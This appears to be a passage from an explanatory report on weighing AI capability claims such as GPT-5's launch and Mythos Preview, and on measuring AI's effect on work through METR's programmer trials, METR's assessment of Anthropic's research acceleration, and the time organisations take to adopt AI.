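Later systems showed similar abilities. Mythos 5, released in June, was modestly better than Mythos Preview on cybersecurity tests. In November, OpenAI announced an automated system that had found, confirmed and written patches for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. By then, a second company had achieved results on a similar scale, but again we can't tell from a count of flaws what an older model would have found for the same money.

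### The disappointing launch of GPT-5

Many people called GPT-5 a disappointment after it came out on 7 August 2025. Because of its name, people compared it with GPT-4, which had been a large improvement over GPT-3.5, and some took the lack of an obvious leap as a sign that progress was stalling. Dismissing a model is also a claim about capability, and it needs evidence too.

According to Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 had the highest score of any model at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its score of 150 is set by convention, but its lead over other models depends on measured results.

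| Earlier OpenAI model | Months before GPT-5 | GPT-5's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 2 | 2.5 |
| o3 | 4 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 21.2 |
| GPT-4 | 29 | 23.8 |

By this measure, GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 was almost twice the 13-point gain over GPT-3.5 that had made GPT-4 famous. It felt smaller to people who followed the field because most of the gain had already come with o1 and o3. GPT-5 was only a small improvement on o3, and METR's time horizon likewise rose by only about a quarter. The improvement was much larger for people who moved straight from GPT-4o.

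It was wrong to infer from GPT-5's small step that progress had slowed. GPT-5 was almost exactly on Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models, which gives 149.9 for the day it came out.

A single launch could not have shown a slowdown. Over the four months between o3 and GPT-5, scores would rise about 4.3 points at the reasoning models' pace of 14 points a year, and 1.9 points at the plain models' pace of 6 points a year. That difference of 2.5 points is smaller than the 90 per cent interval for o3's score alone, which is 3.2 points wide. After a full year, the difference would be 8 points, which is much easier to detect.

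By December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 155.1, with an interval of 153.0 to 157.2. Growth of 6 points a year would have put the best score at about 152. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5, so the best score had risen by almost 15 points a year since GPT-5.

The false Erdős claim encouraged the same kind of conclusion. In *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) took the episode as the latest sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". Olson was right that Weil's announcement was misleading. But a false report about ten problems is evidence of how carefully a company's staff announce results, and only weak evidence of what its next model will do. Seven months later, a newer OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

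The index favours checkable answers, so it can't show whether complaints about GPT-5's writing or conversational manner were justified. Those complaints were a reason to prefer another model, but not to expect progress to stop.

### First-day answers and slow ones

| Claim | Tests that decided it | When the answer was available |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems | Novelty | First day |
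| An OpenAI model proved local smoothing | Novelty and a check in Lean | On publication |
| Mythos Preview was a leap in building exploits | Outside measurement and comparison with other models | Within about two months |
| Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws | Comparison with older models at equal cost | Still unsettled in June |
| Mythos Preview began progress at four times the old rate | Persistence | After about two months |
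| GPT-5 showed that progress had slowed | Persistence | After four months |

The test of persistence takes time because it requires other models or other users. People can apply most of the other tests on the first day if the developer publishes enough. OpenAI could have released its Navier–Stokes proof before calling reporters. Anthropic had a good reason to keep the flaws secret, but it could have given Claude Opus 4.6 the same programs, instructions and token budget as Mythos Preview and published how many flaws each model found. Those two numbers would have revealed nothing to an attacker and done much to answer the question that Epoch AI still could not settle two months later.

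## Whether higher scores change practical work

A model can be as capable as its developer claims and still change little about how people work. To find out whether a model changes their work, researchers have to measure the work itself, with and without the model. Most careful attempts so far concern software development and AI research.

### Programmers who were slower with AI

METR ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, which took about two hours each. A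 simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a 95 per cent interval of 2 to 39 per cent. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a saving of 39 per cent and machine-learning specialists 38 per cent.

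Becker and colleagues looked for causes of the slowdown in screen recordings, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence for five of 21 possible causes: too much faith in AI, the programmers' own deep knowledge of the code, the size and complexity of the projects, unreliable AI output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. The programmers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions and spent 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well. Inexperience with Cursor is a less likely cause, since the programmers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it.

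The trial doesn't show that AI slowed programmers down in general. Its result may not apply to newcomers to a project or people starting a small one from scratch, who have much less prior knowledge for the AI to match. The tools it tested are also old by now. But people who had just spent many hours with a tool were wrong about whether it had helped them, which is still a reason to discount every later survey that asks people how much faster AI makes them.

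### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February 2026 it reported that the results were unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI (METR, 2026). It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made recruitment harder. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take them 20.

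Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI cuts four of them to 15 minutes and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves three hours out of ten. If the developer leaves those four tasks out of a trial of AI, the trial will find no saving.

In the raw results, the estimated time saving was 18 per cent for the original programmers and 4 per cent for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include no effect, and the first runs from a saving of 38 per cent to a loss of 9 per cent. METR thinks these figures are probably lower bounds and that AI was helping developers more than it had a year earlier. Some participants also couldn't say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while an agent ran, and one never finished any of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

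The refusals are weak evidence that AI had become more useful, since people gave up paid work to keep using it. But a tool can make work more pleasant without making it faster, and some participants in the first trial had said that using AI took less effort.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking separately about speed and value because the two can differ a lot. If AI lets a researcher build an interactive chart in one hour instead of ten, the speed gain is tenfold, but the gain in value is close to nothing if the chart isn't important for the project. The median answer was a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value, depending on how METR phrased the question.

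Even the lower figures may be too high. Looking back, the median respondent put the gain in value for March 2025 at 1.3x, yet METR's first trial, under way that month, was measuring a slowdown. The two groups did different work, so the results don't contradict each other, but the gap shows how easily such answers can go wrong. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

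In November, METR tried a design that avoids the problem of refusals. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants used AI and had eight hours of active human time to make the same script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

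This is good evidence that a better model helps people who already use one. It doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI, and the task suits AI unusually well because timing the result immediately shows whether a change helped. No trial in 2026 has reliably measured the difference between working with and without AI. For technical workers in general, a reasonable guess is a gain in value of somewhat less than 2x in early 2026, though this rests mostly on self-reports.

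### From more code to more research

Anthropic's staff have access to better models than the public does, and large budgets for running them. They merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what eight times the code implies for research. If AI speeds up coding only, and M is the increase in code and β the share of time that researchers used to spend coding, a standard economic model gives

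researcher speed-up = M^β

With M at 8 and β at a half, the speed-up is the square root of 8, or 2.83x. The result stays within 3 per cent of that figure whether code is a poor or a good replacement for other research work, such as thinking and planning experiments. If code is a poor replacement, AI must have made coding at least 23 times faster to produce so much of it, and researchers have gained a lot of time for other things. If code is a good replacement, coding became only about five times faster, but researchers now do much more of it.

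M is the weak point. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though the estimate is very uncertain. Dividing by that factor leaves 4.4 times the code. If AI also helps more with unimportant code than with important code, the speed-up falls to about 2x. Kwa settles on 2.5x, but others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

When researchers work faster, overall progress speeds up by less, because experiments also need compute. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which, if compute stays fixed, the overall speed-up equals the researchers' speed-up raised to the power of 0.55. A 2.5x speed-up for researchers then gives an overall speed-up of 1.66x, and doubling the pace of progress requires a 3.5x speed-up for researchers.

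Anthropic's staff have given higher figures, with a median estimate of a fourfold increase in output in a March 2026 survey. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered that very unlikely if it meant that AI was as useful as having everyone do everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast. METR had similar doubts about Anthropic's earlier surveys. Its review of the company's February risk report (METR, 2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and coarse questions.

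### METR's assessment of Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR then had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff studying Anthropic from inside the company between 12 August and 29 October. The staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but received free tokens from Anthropic. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

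METR estimates that Anthropic has progressed twice as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 until then, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is Anthropic's capability index, AECI, which has been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

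The estimate also depends on which models the analysis covers. With models from all developers, it drops to 1.4x. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Mowshowitz notes that including recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x, and that someone who looked only at released models could still see a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace.

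METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration and calls this judgement substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, so AI assistance alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level.

This matters for a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which covers progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. As Cotra describes it, the company reaches the threshold when capability improves twice as fast as it did before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. If the threshold required AI to account for the whole doubling, Anthropic would fall just short of it by METR's central figures.

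Anthropic's statements have moved towards METR's. In April the company said that AI fell well short of doubling its pace. In August it told the public that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August document gave a less certain answer, with a central estimate just below two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

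Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and which findings depended on it. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

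The assessment therefore meets only some of the tests for a claim of capability. An outside body made the judgement with far more information than outsiders usually get, and it published its uncertainty, but nobody else can repeat the analysis. Unlike the AECI figure, the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration depends on the hidden evidence.

### What else could have made Anthropic faster

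The main rival explanation, suggested by nostalgebraist, is that Anthropic sped up because it greatly expanded reinforcement learning, as OpenAI had done a year earlier. If so, AI assistance was more a side effect of better models than their cause.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That rules out the version of the rival explanation in which Anthropic trained with more compute, but doesn't clearly rule out the possibility that it moved a larger share of the same compute to reinforcement learning. METR could have checked the second possibility because it saw compute figures for each area of training, but its readers can't.

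METR thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. dprkay points out that two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

Anthropic's pace should fall back in 2027 if the boost came mainly from expanding reinforcement learning, but hold or rise if it came mainly from AI assistance, since the assistants will improve. The boost from reinforcement learning should fade once it takes up a large part of the training budget. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January update, projected that the faster trend in time horizons across the industry would slow for this reason in 2026 or 2027. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning's share is already very high and may be impossible to double again. METR found no obvious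 bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks.

The two causes may also have worked together. Reinforcement learning needs many tasks that can be marked automatically, and agents are good at the kind of programming needed to write them. AI could therefore help a company expand its reasoning training faster, which would make any percentage split between the two causes partly arbitrary.

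### Work that calls for judgement

Choosing which experiment to run is harder to automate than running it. In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues therefore included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Press accounts differ on how useful the researchers found the designs. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. The safer conclusion is that models were weaker at this work than at coding. Rating designs only as "useful" or "not useful" can also hide progress, as all-or-nothing marking does in arithmetic, because a design with one serious flaw gets the same rating as a hopeless one.

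Judging philosophical arguments is a reasonable proxy for research judgement, because both require telling good reasoning from bad without an answer key. But the lack of a key also makes the results hard to interpret. A third party can establish who is right when a model and human markers disagree about a proof, but if they disagree about an argument in ethics, the model may be wrong or may be applying a different standard for what makes an argument good.

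The companies' own reports fit these results. In April, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI also expected overall progress to grow more slowly than its counts of code and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

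### What a benchmark leaves out of a job

Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions, but many of a job's requirements are unwritten. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a fix for the projects in their trial, but would leave out documentation, break the project's style rules or omit important tests. An automatic grader that tested only the main function would have passed work that the maintainers would have sent back.

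Feedback on practical decisions is also slower. A coding agent learns within seconds that a test has failed, and training can reward it thousands of times a day. A company that changes its prices may wait a year to find out whether it was right, and by then other things have changed as well. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such decisions, so high scores in coding and maths are weak evidence of how well a model would make them.

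Then someone has to check the result. Suppose it takes 20 minutes to instruct an AI and review what it produces, and the reviewer has to do the task by hand whenever the result is no good. The expected time is

20 minutes + (1 − share accepted) × time by hand

| Share accepted | Newcomer, 60 minutes by hand | Expert, 30 minutes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 54 minutes | 37 minutes |
| 67% | 40 minutes | 30 minutes |
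| 90% | 26 minutes | 23 minutes |

At 44 per cent reliability, the AI saves the newcomer a little time but slows the expert down by seven minutes. The expert breaks even at two thirds and saves time above that. Better models can therefore turn a slowdown into a speed-up without any sudden change in ability. At 90 per cent, though, most of the remaining time goes on instructions and review, so further gains in reliability save little more time unless people can safely check less.

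Reliability also varies from one part of a job to another. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded on 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed on 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. A manager can't decide which research tasks to hand over from the 46 per cent average alone. Someone first has to find out which tasks the agents do well, and the answer changes with each new model.

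This use of agents is also expensive. Some researchers ran up bills of as much as $23,000 a day, enough to pay about 29 engineers for eight hours at $100 an hour. A leading AI company may consider that good value, but a business with an ordinary software budget can learn little from that company's experience about what to expect.

Finally, an organisation has to change how it works. Suppose a bug fix takes two hours to write and then waits three days for a colleague's approval. If AI cuts the writing to 12 minutes, the customer gets the fix less than two hours sooner. If everyone writes ten times as many fixes, the queue for approval may grow. The organisation benefits fully only after it changes who reviews what, which fixes can skip review and how many reviewers it has.

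### How long adoption takes

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their scepticism on such delays. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and the spread of those products through the economy. That spread depends on how fast people, organisations and laws change, which better models do not directly affect. They compare AI with electricity. Factories gained little when their owners merely replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, and owners took decades to redesign buildings and working methods around electric power.

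Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that scores on professional exams are weak evidence of ability to do professional work, because lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. METR's November test results did not surprise Kapoor, according to Newsroom America. He welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

Adoption in software has not taken decades, however. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and its 2026 study of how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. Users of Claude Code spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. A programmer can start using an agent in an afternoon, test much of its work automatically and undo a bad change, all of which are harder in a hospital. People can also use a tool without benefiting from it, as METR's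 first trial showed.

The most serious reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI research has few of the delays they describe. An AI company's staff can use a model before release, without a sales process or an outside regulator's approval for each use. Cotra argues that if AI makes this research faster, the next model arrives sooner and helps more. Slow adoption elsewhere would do little to stop that cycle, as long as investors kept funding it.

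Faster research could also shorten some delays elsewhere, but not all. Suppose a hospital will need six years to adopt an AI system: two until models are reliable enough, one to connect the system to its records, and three for clinical trials, approval and staff training. Doubling the pace of AI research takes one year off the total. If agents also halve the connection time, the wait falls to four and a half years. The three years for trials, approval and training depend on how quickly patients respond to treatment, regulators decide and staff learn. AI might speed up a trial's paperwork, but a trial that measures five-year survival still has to follow patients for five years.

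National productivity figures vary too much from year to year to settle the dispute easily. US output per hour has grown by about 2 per cent a year on average since the late 1940s, but in some years it has fallen and in others it has risen by more than 4 per cent. If AI made workers who produce 5 per cent of the country's output 20 per cent more productive within a year, it would add one percentage point to national productivity growth. That is a very large effect for one technology, but well within the normal variation.

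One year's growth in output per hour can't establish whether AI is useful. Output per hour also rises when companies buy other new equipment, or when a recession puts less productive firms out of business. Growth may be weak even if AI is useful, because companies may be spending time on reorganisation that raises output only later, and because the statistics miss some improvements in quality. Comparing similar companies that adopted the same AI system at different dates would give better evidence, particularly if the order of adoption was random.
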